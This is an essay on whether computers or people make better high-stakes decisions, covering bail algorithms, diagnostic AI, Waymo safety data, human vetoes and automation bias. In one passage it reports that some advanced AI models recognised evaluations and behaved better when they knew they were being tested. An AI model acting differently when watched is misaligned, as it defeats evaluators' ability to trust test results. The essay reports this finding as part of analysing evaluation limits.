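For decisions that hardly ever arise, the arithmetic is hopeless. Suppose a computer had to judge whether a warning of nuclear attack was genuine, and that a serious warning came once every ten years. It would take 300 warnings, or 3,000 years, to show an error rate below 1%. After forty years and four correct answers, the record would rule out only error rates above about 53%. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few cases, but the exact formula still works.)

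No country with an early-warning system has yet suffered a nuclear attack, so a program that answered "false alarm" to every warning would have a perfect record. Engineers could run thousands of simulated attacks, but the results would be only as good as the simulations, which nobody can check against a real attack. The officers who answer these warnings don't have a long enough record either, so nobody can show from past cases whether officers or computers judge them better.

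### Fewer errors, worse results

Even a very long track record can't show which decision maker is better until someone decides how much each kind of error matters. Suppose people and a computer each handle 10,000 similar cases. People make 400 minor errors and 100 grave ones, while the computer makes 150 of each. The computer makes 200 fewer errors overall but 50 more grave ones.

If one grave error counts as much as w minor ones, the people's errors add up to 400 + 100w and the computer's to 150 + 150w. The computer does worse when its total is higher, which happens when 50w is more than 250, that is, when w is more than 5.

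| Weight of a grave error (w) | People's total | Computer's total | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 300 | Computer |
| 5 | 900 | 900 | Neither |
| 10 | 1,400 | 1,650 | People |

In the bail court, a minor error might be an unnecessary week in jail, and a grave one might be releasing a defendant who then commits a burglary. Two people can agree on how many errors of each kind there were and still disagree about who should decide. Someone who thinks a burglary is as bad as three unnecessary weeks in jail should prefer the computer, while someone who thinks it is as bad as ten should prefer the judges. More cases would not resolve their disagreement, so a track record can't settle the choice without politics. Someone who holds the comparative view can still say that people should choose how much weight to give each kind of error and then see who does better.

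It can also be unclear what should count as an error. A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if the judge doesn't intervene. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue that a court needs to know what would happen under each decision it could make. Some defendants will stay out of trouble whether or not the judge demands cash bail, and some will offend either way. Cash bail stops others from offending, and it may push a few into it. A high score doesn't distinguish defendants whom bail would stop from those who would offend anyway, so a program could predict offending accurately and still recommend bail for many defendants on whom it has no effect.

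Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a similar point in *Against Predictive Optimization*. A forecast is all you need to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't change the weather. They looked for real decisions about people that likewise don't change the outcome being predicted, and found none. Jailing someone before trial, for example, plainly affects what that person does, and may still affect it after release.

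### The outcomes nobody sees

All of this assumes that someone can tell which decisions were errors. In the bail court, the file shows when a judge released a defendant who then disappeared, but it usually can't show when a judge jailed a defendant who would have come back. The file may even make jailing that defendant look like a good decision, because, as *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes, defendants in jail practically always appear in court.

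Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision maker selects which cases will have a known outcome. Banks face it too, since they never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers who tested lending programs only on approved applicants got misleading estimates of the programs' accuracy across all applicants.

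*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to get round the problem. It uses records of arrests in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013, about 758,000 of which led to a decision on release before trial. The researchers trained a machine-learning program on the defendants whom judges had released. The program predicted who would fail to appear in court, using facts in the file such as the current charge and the criminal record.

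The researchers relied on two features of the courts to compare the program with the judges. Within the same courtroom and shift, it was more or less a matter of chance which judge heard which case, so the judges faced similar defendants. Some judges were also much more lenient than others. If a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, the researchers can have the program pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. That leaves 80 people free, the same number as under the strict judge, and all 80 outcomes are on record because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of these 80 miss court than of the strict judge's 80, the program was better at choosing whom to jail.

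This method can show what would happen if the program jailed people whom a judge released, but it can't show what would happen if the program released people whom a judge jailed. To estimate the effect of letting the program rank every defendant, Kleinberg and colleagues had to use released defendants with similar files to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

In one simulation, the program could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the program could achieve this while also reducing racial disparities.

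The most obvious objection is that judges know things the files leave out. A judge may notice that a defendant is drunk, or that an employer has come to vouch for them. If judges jailed some people over warning signs missing from the file, those people would have behaved worse if released than the freed defendants who looked the same on paper, and the simulation would be too optimistic. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates that ignore such information may be badly biased. Researchers can test how sensitive their results are to the missing information, but according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, every method of filling in the missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify.

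Judges may also have aims that aren't built into the program. A judge who releases a risky nineteen-year-old may have estimated the risk correctly and decided that jail would do too much damage at that age. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2022 draft, published in a journal in 2024), Rambachan pointed out that Kleinberg and colleagues had pooled all the judges, which meant assuming that the judges had the same aims and the same private information, and that their aims didn't vary with the defendant's characteristics.

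Rambachan instead tested the 25 busiest judges one at a time, using the same city records. The test compares defendants who are alike in the ways that might affect a judge's aims, such as race and age. A judge fails if a group they released missed court more often than a group they jailed would have, even on the worst plausible estimate for the jailed group. Neither private information nor any aim that depends only on those characteristics can explain such a choice. At least 20% of the judges failed, and they tended to treat low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike.

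This finding is more modest than a 24.7% fall in crime, but it needs weaker assumptions and is harder to dismiss. It also supports a more modest policy of automating only the decisions in which these judges made systematic mistakes. That policy did at least as well as leaving the judges in charge. Replacing the judges entirely had an ambiguous effect that depended on the weight given to missed court dates compared with time in jail. With some weights, full automation made the worst-case result up to 25% worse. The weight given to each error therefore changes the answer in real data, as it did in the example with 10,000 imaginary cases.

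An experiment can avoid some of the guesswork. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where chance determined whether the judge saw a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. Nobody knows how many defendants in either group would have behaved well if released without cash bail, but because chance formed the groups, the proportion should be about the same in both. If the judge released more of these defendants without cash bail after seeing the score, the judge must have demanded cash from fewer of them. The researchers could therefore calculate the difference between the error rates with and without the score, without knowing either rate.

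The score made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. The trial never let the score decide alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range of possible results for how it would have compared with the judge, but the range was narrow enough to be informative. The score alone tended to do worse, particularly by recommending cash bail for people who would not have offended. The Public Safety Assessment is a simple points system based on age and criminal history, while the New York program learned from a very large set of cases, so this result doesn't refute the New York study. It does mean that a good result for one bail program is poor evidence for another.

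### Arrests in place of crimes

Even when a defendant goes free, the records may not show whether they commit a crime. Courts can count arrests, but an arrest is a proxy, a measurable outcome that stands in for the one that matters. In a trial of the same risk score in Utah, Imai and colleagues recorded new criminal activity when a defendant received an arrest or citation for an offence that could lead to jail. This measure counts a released defendant who commits a burglary without being caught as a success, and an innocent one whom the police arrest by mistake as a failure.

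Such mistakes might not matter much if they were random, but they may follow a pattern. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct. A program could then become very good at predicting arrests partly by learning where the police go. A longer record would not expose the problem, because researchers check the program's predictions against the same arrests it learned from. The comparison with judges is also unfair, since the program was built to predict arrests and a judge may be trying to predict something else, such as whether a defendant is dangerous.

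Missed court dates have the same weakness. The Utah trial counted a failure to appear when a court issued a warrant after a missed date, so the count could include both people who fled and people who got the day wrong. In the New York headline figures, "crime" mostly means failing to appear, the risk that judges there had to assess. The main result, 24.7%, is therefore not a figure for burglaries and assaults, which the study looked at separately.

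Developers are more tempted to use a proxy when the outcome that matters is rare. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that abolishes its minimum driving age and gives licences to applicants whom a program considers unlikely to crash. Because crashes are fairly rare, the developers use speeding violations to measure risk, and safety improves much less than they expected. Their choice was understandable, since waiting for enough crashes could have taken years, but it gave them a large record of speeding violations instead of the crashes they needed to predict.

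When a standard is fuzzy, people may not even agree on a proxy for it. MYCIN's record consisted of experts' approval, and no later event shows whether a court's sentence was merciful enough.

### Will the record carry over?

The 3/n rule describes one system working in one set of conditions, but in practice both the system and the way people use it usually change. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a message to a system safety mailing list, quotes Lorenzo Strigini's summary of the assumption behind the RAND calculation, that neither changes.

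*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) leaves open how far findings from 2008 to 2013 apply to the system New York has had since it changed its bail law in 2019. Results can also differ between places at the same time. When the judge and the Public Safety Assessment disagreed, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher in Dane County, while the judge was usually harsher in Utah. Utah judges who hadn't seen the score demanded cash bail despite a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases, and did the opposite in only 5%. The scores work the same way everywhere, but each place has its own judges and its own rules for turning scores into recommendations. The tool could therefore have the opposite effect in a county that adopted it because of its record elsewhere.

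People may also change their behaviour once they know how a program decides. In the imaginary state with the driving licences, families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores. The program learned what kind of driver lived in those neighbourhoods before anyone had a reason to move there for a licence.

Software may also have changed since it earned its record. A court may buy a bail program with an excellent record and, after two years of updates, be running a very different program under the same name. The vendor can freeze the program, which preserves both the evidence and any known faults, or improve it and lose some of the evidence. Kalra and Paddock expected verifying each improvement in self-driving cars to take many millions of miles. The old record is still useful, particularly after a small change, but it is hard to say how useful, because a small change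 in code can have large effects.

Every copy of a program also shares the same flaws. Suppose a city has a hundred judges who each make ten bad errors a year for different reasons, or about 1,000 in total. A program replaces them all and makes no errors for nine years. In the tenth, the police change the way they code old convictions, and the program makes 10,000 errors. The yearly average is the same, but anyone who checked after nine years would have found a flawless record. None of the cases in those years tested the flaw, because they all used the old coding. The new coding would be less likely to mislead a hundred different judges in the same way, and some of them might notice that the others were making strange decisions.

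A newer difficulty is that some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators found that advanced models could often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. In some experiments, models behaved better when they recognised the test and misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed that recognition. The effect varied considerably between models and between tests. A machine can behave this way without intending to deceive. Volkswagen, for example, sold diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted.

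More testing does not solve this problem. If a model recognises every test, 10,000 good results show only how it behaves in tests, and the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on its failure rate in tests, not in real use. Evaluators can try to make their tests indistinguishable from real use, or they can collect a record from real use, where a failure does real harm.

### Do people have better records?

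Supporters of the comparative view can accept nearly all of this and point out that people's records have the same gaps. A judge who jails a defendant doesn't find out what would have happened otherwise, and so can't learn from the decision if it was a mistake. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that official figures on human driving miss about a quarter of injuries. Judges also change over time, move between courts and perhaps take more care when someone is watching. New judges are allowed to decide cases without first showing a record of 300 without error.

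Judges are rarely scored. Economists needed five years of city records to find that at least a fifth of New York's busiest judges were making systematic mistakes, and they could test judges individually only because each of the 25 had heard at least 5,000 cases. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who also worked on the New York bail study, has written with colleagues that criminal justice is "inconsistent in its judgments, mistaken in its predictions, and disparate in its impacts", and that the same judge treats cases differently from one day to the next.

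If self-driving cars are safer, each year spent waiting for better evidence also means avoidable deaths. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raises the possibility that cars allowed on the road early would improve faster and save more lives overall, but it also warns that one bad crash could cause a backlash that stops the industry.

The reply works against anyone who demands a perfect record from computers and none from people, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. If the judges' record and the program's both have large gaps, the court doesn't know which is better. A supporter of the comparative view then has no more right to assume the program is better than an opponent has to assume the judges are. Wang and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the people who build and deploy such programs. The danger of shared errors gives this some support, since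 a bad program could harm defendants in every courtroom that uses it, while a bad judge harms those in only one.

That is a reason to require much more evidence before replacing every judge in a city than before running a small trial that the court can stop. Kalra and Paddock recommended something similar for cars, with pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as the results come in. A bail court could randomly assign defendants to a judge or to the program. The program would release some people whom a judge would have jailed, and the court would learn what they do. But to learn this, it would have to free some defendants whom its own judges consider dangerous.

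## Do computers decide better than people, and does a human veto help?

Psychologists compared people's predictions with those of formulas long before computers could diagnose anyone. In 1954 the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of twenty studies that compared how well skilled professionals and simple statistical rules predicted outcomes such as students' performance and which prisoners would break parole. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, the rules consistently did better, and many clinicians refused to believe it.

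The two methods differ in how they combine the facts. A parole officer using the clinical method reads the file, perhaps talks it over with colleagues, and forms an opinion. The mechanical method puts the facts into an equation, for instance by adding points for each earlier offence and subtracting some for age, and the total is the prediction. The same facts always produce the same total, whereas a parole officer may judge the same file differently when tired.

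*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially more accurate than clinicians in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially less accurate in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. So clinicians don't necessarily predict badly, but a formula usually does about as well or better, and it is much cheaper.

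Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures*, counted eight cases where clinicians clearly beat the formula. The cases had no field or profession in common, but in nearly all of them the clinicians had more information than the formula. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to that advantage and to luck. A clinic can often remove the advantage by giving the formula the missing facts. It can't if, as Lederberg thought, some knowledge of other people comes only from having lived as a human being. But if that knowledge helped much with prediction, clinicians should have won more often in studies of human behaviour.

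### Language models and doctors

The formulas in these studies each predicted one thing from a short list of facts. Language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can read a whole case history and suggest both a diagnosis and a treatment. They now beat doctors on written cases. MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that works through a simulated case and chooses which tests to order, found the right diagnosis in 83.2% of 304 hard cases, while generalist physicians found it in 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, it scored 80.3% and the physicians scored 46.8%. It also chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

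A gap of 47 percentage points is too large to dismiss, but a written case gives a doctor clearer information than a patient does. Somebody has already established the diagnosis and recorded the facts that led to it, whereas a patient may describe the pain badly or forget to mention a drug. A generalist would also normally refer someone with such a puzzling illness to a specialist.

The results are less dramatic with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE on 100 patients of a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, and the doctor received the transcript with AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. The final diagnosis, taken from the patient's chart eight weeks later, was on that list in 90% of cases and among the top three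 in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know whether they were judging AMIE or a doctor found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment plans. The doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

This is a good result for AMIE, but the doctors and AMIE worked under different conditions. The doctors could read AMIE's list before making their own, which may have improved their diagnoses, and AMIE could not examine anyone. The study also excluded mental health complaints, known pregnancies and anyone who needed emergency care, so it provides little evidence about the patients for whom a mistake would be most dangerous.

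A much larger trial in Kenya measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics where clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care. The researchers randomly chose which of 103 officers got advice from a language model. The model commented automatically on their notes as they worked, and the officers could ignore its comments.

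Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the advice and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the advice, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Experts did judge the advised officers' diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often. Better decisions may make little difference when nearly everyone recovers anyway, or the benefit may have been too small to detect. The researchers were told that detecting a modest effect on hospitalisation and death would take more than 100,000 patients.

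Neither trial let the program treat anyone on its own. The trials are therefore evidence for having a capable program advise doctors and clinical officers, but only indirect evidence for letting the program decide.

### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Driverless taxis probably have the best public record of any system that makes life-and-death decisions with nobody at the controls. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance (roughly 183 instead of 1,024), and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone (roughly 3 instead of 58).

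The human totals are estimates, and they depend on which driving Waymo chooses as its benchmark. The company starts with crashes that police recorded in the same cities, counting only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis used, which leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most, because crowded centres are riskier per mile than quiet suburbs. It also raises the human figure for injuries to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

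These choices greatly affect the percentages. The taxis had slightly more injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco (0.67) than in Phoenix (0.56). Yet the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, because the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 1.95. The correction for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, the overall human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and the taxis' rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

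A company has an interest in choosing a flattering benchmark, so it helps that an institute funded by insurers has made its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Federal rules require companies to report bumps that no ordinary driver would report to the police, so the researchers removed trivial crashes from the automated figures and left the human figures unchanged. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of 736 crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

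From 2021 to 2024, on this measure, Waymo's taxis had 1.28 crashes per million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers' 4.06, as Smart Cities Dive reported. IIHS found that the injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as the company's figure despite the different method and shorter period. The results varied by city. IIHS put the reduction in all reportable crashes at 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the taxis crashed 4% more often than people, though the sample was small.

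Both comparisons use the average driver, an average that includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. This is the right benchmark for a city that wants to know what would happen if taxis replaced a typical mix of car journeys. It is less useful to a careful, sober driver deciding whether to leave the car at home, or to a city where the taxis would mostly replace bus journeys.

The record is also weaker on deaths than on injuries. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show that they match the human death rate. Waymo's taxis have now driven almost that far, but the calculation assumed that nobody died, and Waymo's main totals combine deaths with serious injuries. The evidence also covers only Waymo, because its competitors don't publish comparable mileage.

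### Where the record is weak or missing

A track record is a good way to judge computers that drive, because crashes are easy to recognise, they happen right after the mistake, and the cars cover enough miles to have many of them. Computers have much less of a track record with events that are rare and may be far in the future.

*Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* cites an earlier review of 17 models, which found that they classified people accurately overall but that their accuracy in predicting a future suicide was close to zero. Both can be true. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 100,000 will die by suicide within a year, and that a model identifies 16 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everyone else. It classifies about 95% of the group correctly, but only 16 of the 5,015 people it flags, or about 0.3%, will die by suicide. A hospital could reasonably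 use the model to decide whom to telephone, but not whom to detain.

Some models have a weak record because nobody has tested them properly. A model can fit the patients it learned from but fail on new ones. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, a review of models for patients with mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders, reports that only 20% of the studies in one earlier review and 29.9% in another had tested their models on outside data.

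Bail falls somewhere in between, given the promising simulation in New York and the disappointing trial in Wisconsin.

For some decisions, such as how merciful a sentence should be or which parent a child should live with, no record compares computers with people, and it is hard to see how anyone could build one. Researchers could measure how often a program agrees with experienced judges, but agreement wouldn't show that the program is better than they are, and each disagreement could be evidence for or against the program.

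### What a veto does to the results

If computers do well at a task but still make mistakes, one compromise is to let the computer decide and have a person overrule its mistakes. Whether this improves the results depends on how often the person also overrules it when it is right.

Suppose each case has only two possible decisions, one of them correct. The computer is right in a fraction a of cases, and the person catches a fraction c of its errors but wrongly overrules a fraction f of its correct decisions. Together they are right in a fraction a + (1 − a)c − af of cases. The veto helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, that is, if (1 − a)c is greater than af. For someone who catches half of the computer's errors, the limits are as follows.

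| Computer's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 cases | Share of correct decisions the person can wrongly overrule before the veto does net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 270 | 18.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 5.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.05% |

A person overseeing a mediocre program can improve its results even if they are fairly careless, but a person overseeing an excellent one must be much better at recognizing its mistakes, because nearly every decision that looks wrong to them is actually right. This is why Moor could imagine cars that became more dangerous when passengers could override them.

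Experiments fit the pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the system's recommendation. To compare results across tasks, the paper uses Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary.

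On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). This loss was larger in tasks that involved choosing between fixed options. Tasks such as writing text or making images showed a small gain over the better of the two, though it could have been chance.

The most important factor was whether people or the system did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the system alone when the system was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that used the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the system was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the system was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time, and the two together 90%. The researchers'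 explanation is that people who are good at a task also tend to know when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it can't tell which of the system's answers are mistakes.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to hand a decision to a computer because it decides better than people, but keep a person involved for safety. A person helps most when the computer is worse at the decision, and in that case there was little reason to hand it over. The effect may have grown since the experiments ended in 2023, because newer systems outperform people at more tasks.

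Doctors also have difficulty using good advice from a computer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

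In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a red alert, its most serious warning. They rated its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officers' response was justified in only 284 cases. Being able to reject bad advice is valuable in principle, but most of the advice the officers rejected was good.

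### Can people learn to do it better?

These results may underestimate people. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that the typical study gave people one session, about 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback on whether their answers were right. People would probably not learn when to trust an unfamiliar program under those conditions.

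Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answers. The person and computer together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone in those conditions (g = 0.12) and slightly worse in the others (g = −0.17), though neither figure differs clearly from zero. The difference was larger when the system also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Explanations seem to help people who can check them against the outcome and mislead those who can't. But none of the experiments deliberately varied the feedback, so the difference may be due to something else about the studies.

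If feedback is what matters, how useful a person is as an overseer depends on the job. Someone who checks a program's bird identifications can look up the right answer, but a bail judge who overrules a program to jail a defendant can't find out what the defendant would have done if released.

How people and computers share the work may matter too. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, which found that teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. It also found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one passed the case to the other. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a broader review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for teams. But the studies usually measured performance on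 the immediate task, not what later happened to patients, and the Kenyan trial shows that the two can differ widely.

### Automation bias

People sometimes overrule a computer's good decisions, but they also accept its bad ones. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system, leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no warning, as when a driver sees brake lights ahead but waits for the car to react. A commission error is following the system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, as the captains who deferred to the Vincennes did.

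Experience and warnings don't reliably prevent this. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30% of people let a partly automated car drive into an object on the road, according to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites a study in which London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a recommendation more when it is wrong.

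People defer to computers too much and also overrule them too much, because they can't tell good output from bad. According to Green, American judges often depart from risk scores, usually to jail someone whose score was low enough for release. That alone doesn't prove the judges wrong, since they may give more weight to preventing crime than the score's designers did. But judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is harder to defend.

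Part of the trouble is that checking a program's predictions is harder than making them. An agency usually adopts a program because it predicts better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. To do this well, they would have to recognise the few cases in which the program is wrong, often without knowing how it reached its answer.

### Oversight as an excuse

Green goes further and argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by computer, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". All of them depended on people being able to catch a program's mistakes, but he found that most of the evidence suggests people can't do so reliably.

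If the safeguard doesn't work, its main effect may be to make a poor program look acceptable. Green's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing. The court doubted the score's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning undermines itself, because there is no reason to use the score unless it sometimes changes a sentence. When it does, its errors matter, and a judge who can't identify them offers no protection.

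An overseer is also a convenient person to blame. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had relied on it, and the police chief called the arrest sloppy investigative work. He had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but they had not chosen to equip the police with such an unreliable system.

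Green wants an agency to show in writing that a program suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The agency would then need public approval before adopting the program. He doesn't conclude that computers should decide alone, but he thinks that if officials wouldn't trust a program without a person watching it, they should fix it or stop using it.

That seems right about programs that are bad on the whole. It is less convincing as a case against overseers, because a safeguard that catches some errors can be worth having even if it misses many. Green himself mentions an evaluation that found staff were able to override many of the errors made by a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. But it is a mistake to count the overseer as a reason to adopt a program that would otherwise fail the test.

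In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem*, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that, with some exceptions, nobody should use an algorithmic tool for high-stakes decisions unless it is significantly "better than human" at the relevant part of the task. They reason that people become complacent about any program that works most of the time. If the program is much better than they are, their complacency does little harm. If it is only about as good, people still need to watch it but will have stopped doing so.

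Waymo's taxis appear to meet this standard for avoiding injuries on city streets. MAI-DxO may well meet it for written cases, but its simulations can't show whether it does for patients. The standard applies to parts of a task, so it also allows the computer to take over the parts it does clearly better while people do the rest without seeing a computer's recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided a task in advance like this. The average result was positive (g = 0.22), but there were too few experiments to rule out chance.

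### The case for keeping the override

Meehl, who played a leading part in showing that formulas beat clinicians, also gave the classic example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would disregard the equation, because it leaves out broken legs, which are too rare to have appeared in the data, and anyone can see that a broken leg makes the trip unlikely.

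People who can overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions, which is one reason they so often make its results worse. A court could limit the damage by allowing an override only for a specific fact the program did not have, such as a hospital record showing that a defendant missed court because of surgery. Whoever overrode the program would have to write down the reason, and the court could later check whether overrides for that kind of reason had turned out well.

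A human veto is also more likely to help when the errors it prevents are much worse than the ones it causes. A computer that is 99% accurate makes 99 correct decisions for every error, so a veto reduces the number of errors only if the person is more than 99 times as likely to overrule an error as a correct decision. But if each error the person catches prevents 50 times as much harm as a mistaken override causes, being about twice as likely is enough to reduce the total harm. This argument doesn't favour a veto everywhere, because a mistaken override might also cause a catastrophe, as when a nuclear commander rejects a real warning. It is strongest where the person can only choose the safer option, for example by stopping a train or delaying an injection until someone has checked the dose.

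People often confuse the veto with the power to stop the whole system. A judge who reviews the bail program's decisions one at a time needs to be good at bail decisions, but an official who can switch the program off only needs to notice that something has changed, for instance that it jailed 15% of defendants last month and 40% this month. A mistake that the program repeats in every courtroom is easier to notice in the totals than in any single file. None of the experiments in which people made results worse tested this power, because they measured answers to individual cases from systems that were working as usual.

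To use the veto, the official needs figures that arrive quickly, the authority to act on them, and judges who can take over the next morning. The official also needs a reason to keep checking, even after years without problems.

In the study of AMIE, a physician watched each conversation live and could interrupt if, for example, a patient became very distressed or the advice seemed likely to cause harm. No physician had to interrupt. But 100 conversations without an interruption rule out only rates above about 3%, so a clinic that saw 10,000 patients a year might still need someone to step in for up to 300 of them.

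## Is a person wronged when no human decides the case?

A veto and an off switch are ways of preventing harm, so a good enough program could make them unnecessary. But some people who hold the categorical view think a computer can wrong the person affected even when it makes no mistake.

Suppose a 22-year-old man with one earlier conviction, for shoplifting, admits that he burgled a neighbour's flat and took a laptop to pay off a debt. A program sentences him to 18 months in prison. The program has a better record than the local judges on everything the county has measured, and an experienced judge who reads the file afterwards says she would have given the same sentence. The man has no grounds to complain about the length of his sentence, but does he have grounds to complain that no person chose it?

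The program's record can't by itself show whether the person is wronged because, as Moor pointed out, being good at making decisions doesn't give one the power to make them. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) gives the example of an excellent investor who isn't entitled to take over an impulsive friend's money.

The example helps the burglar less than it helps the friend, because adults are entitled to run their own finances but not to choose their own sentences. Some authority will sentence the burglar with or without his consent, and if the legislature has given the program that power, the program isn't in the investor's position. The burglar has to show that the legislature owed him a human judge.

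### Huq's four justifications

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, looked for an argument that could show this. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considered four possible justifications for such a right:

1. People decide more accurately than machines.
2. The person affected has an interest in taking part in the decision and in offering reasons.
3. The state owes people a certain kind of decision, which it has reasoned out and which looks at the individual.
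4. Leaving decisions to machines has bad effects on society as a whole, for example on who holds power.

He concluded that none of them supports a general right to a human decision. Every machine decision has some human element, because people write the programs and choose the data. He therefore argued that the right means something only if a person exercises judgement after the program has assessed the individual. The programmers' work wouldn't count, and a judge would have to look at the burglar's own case.

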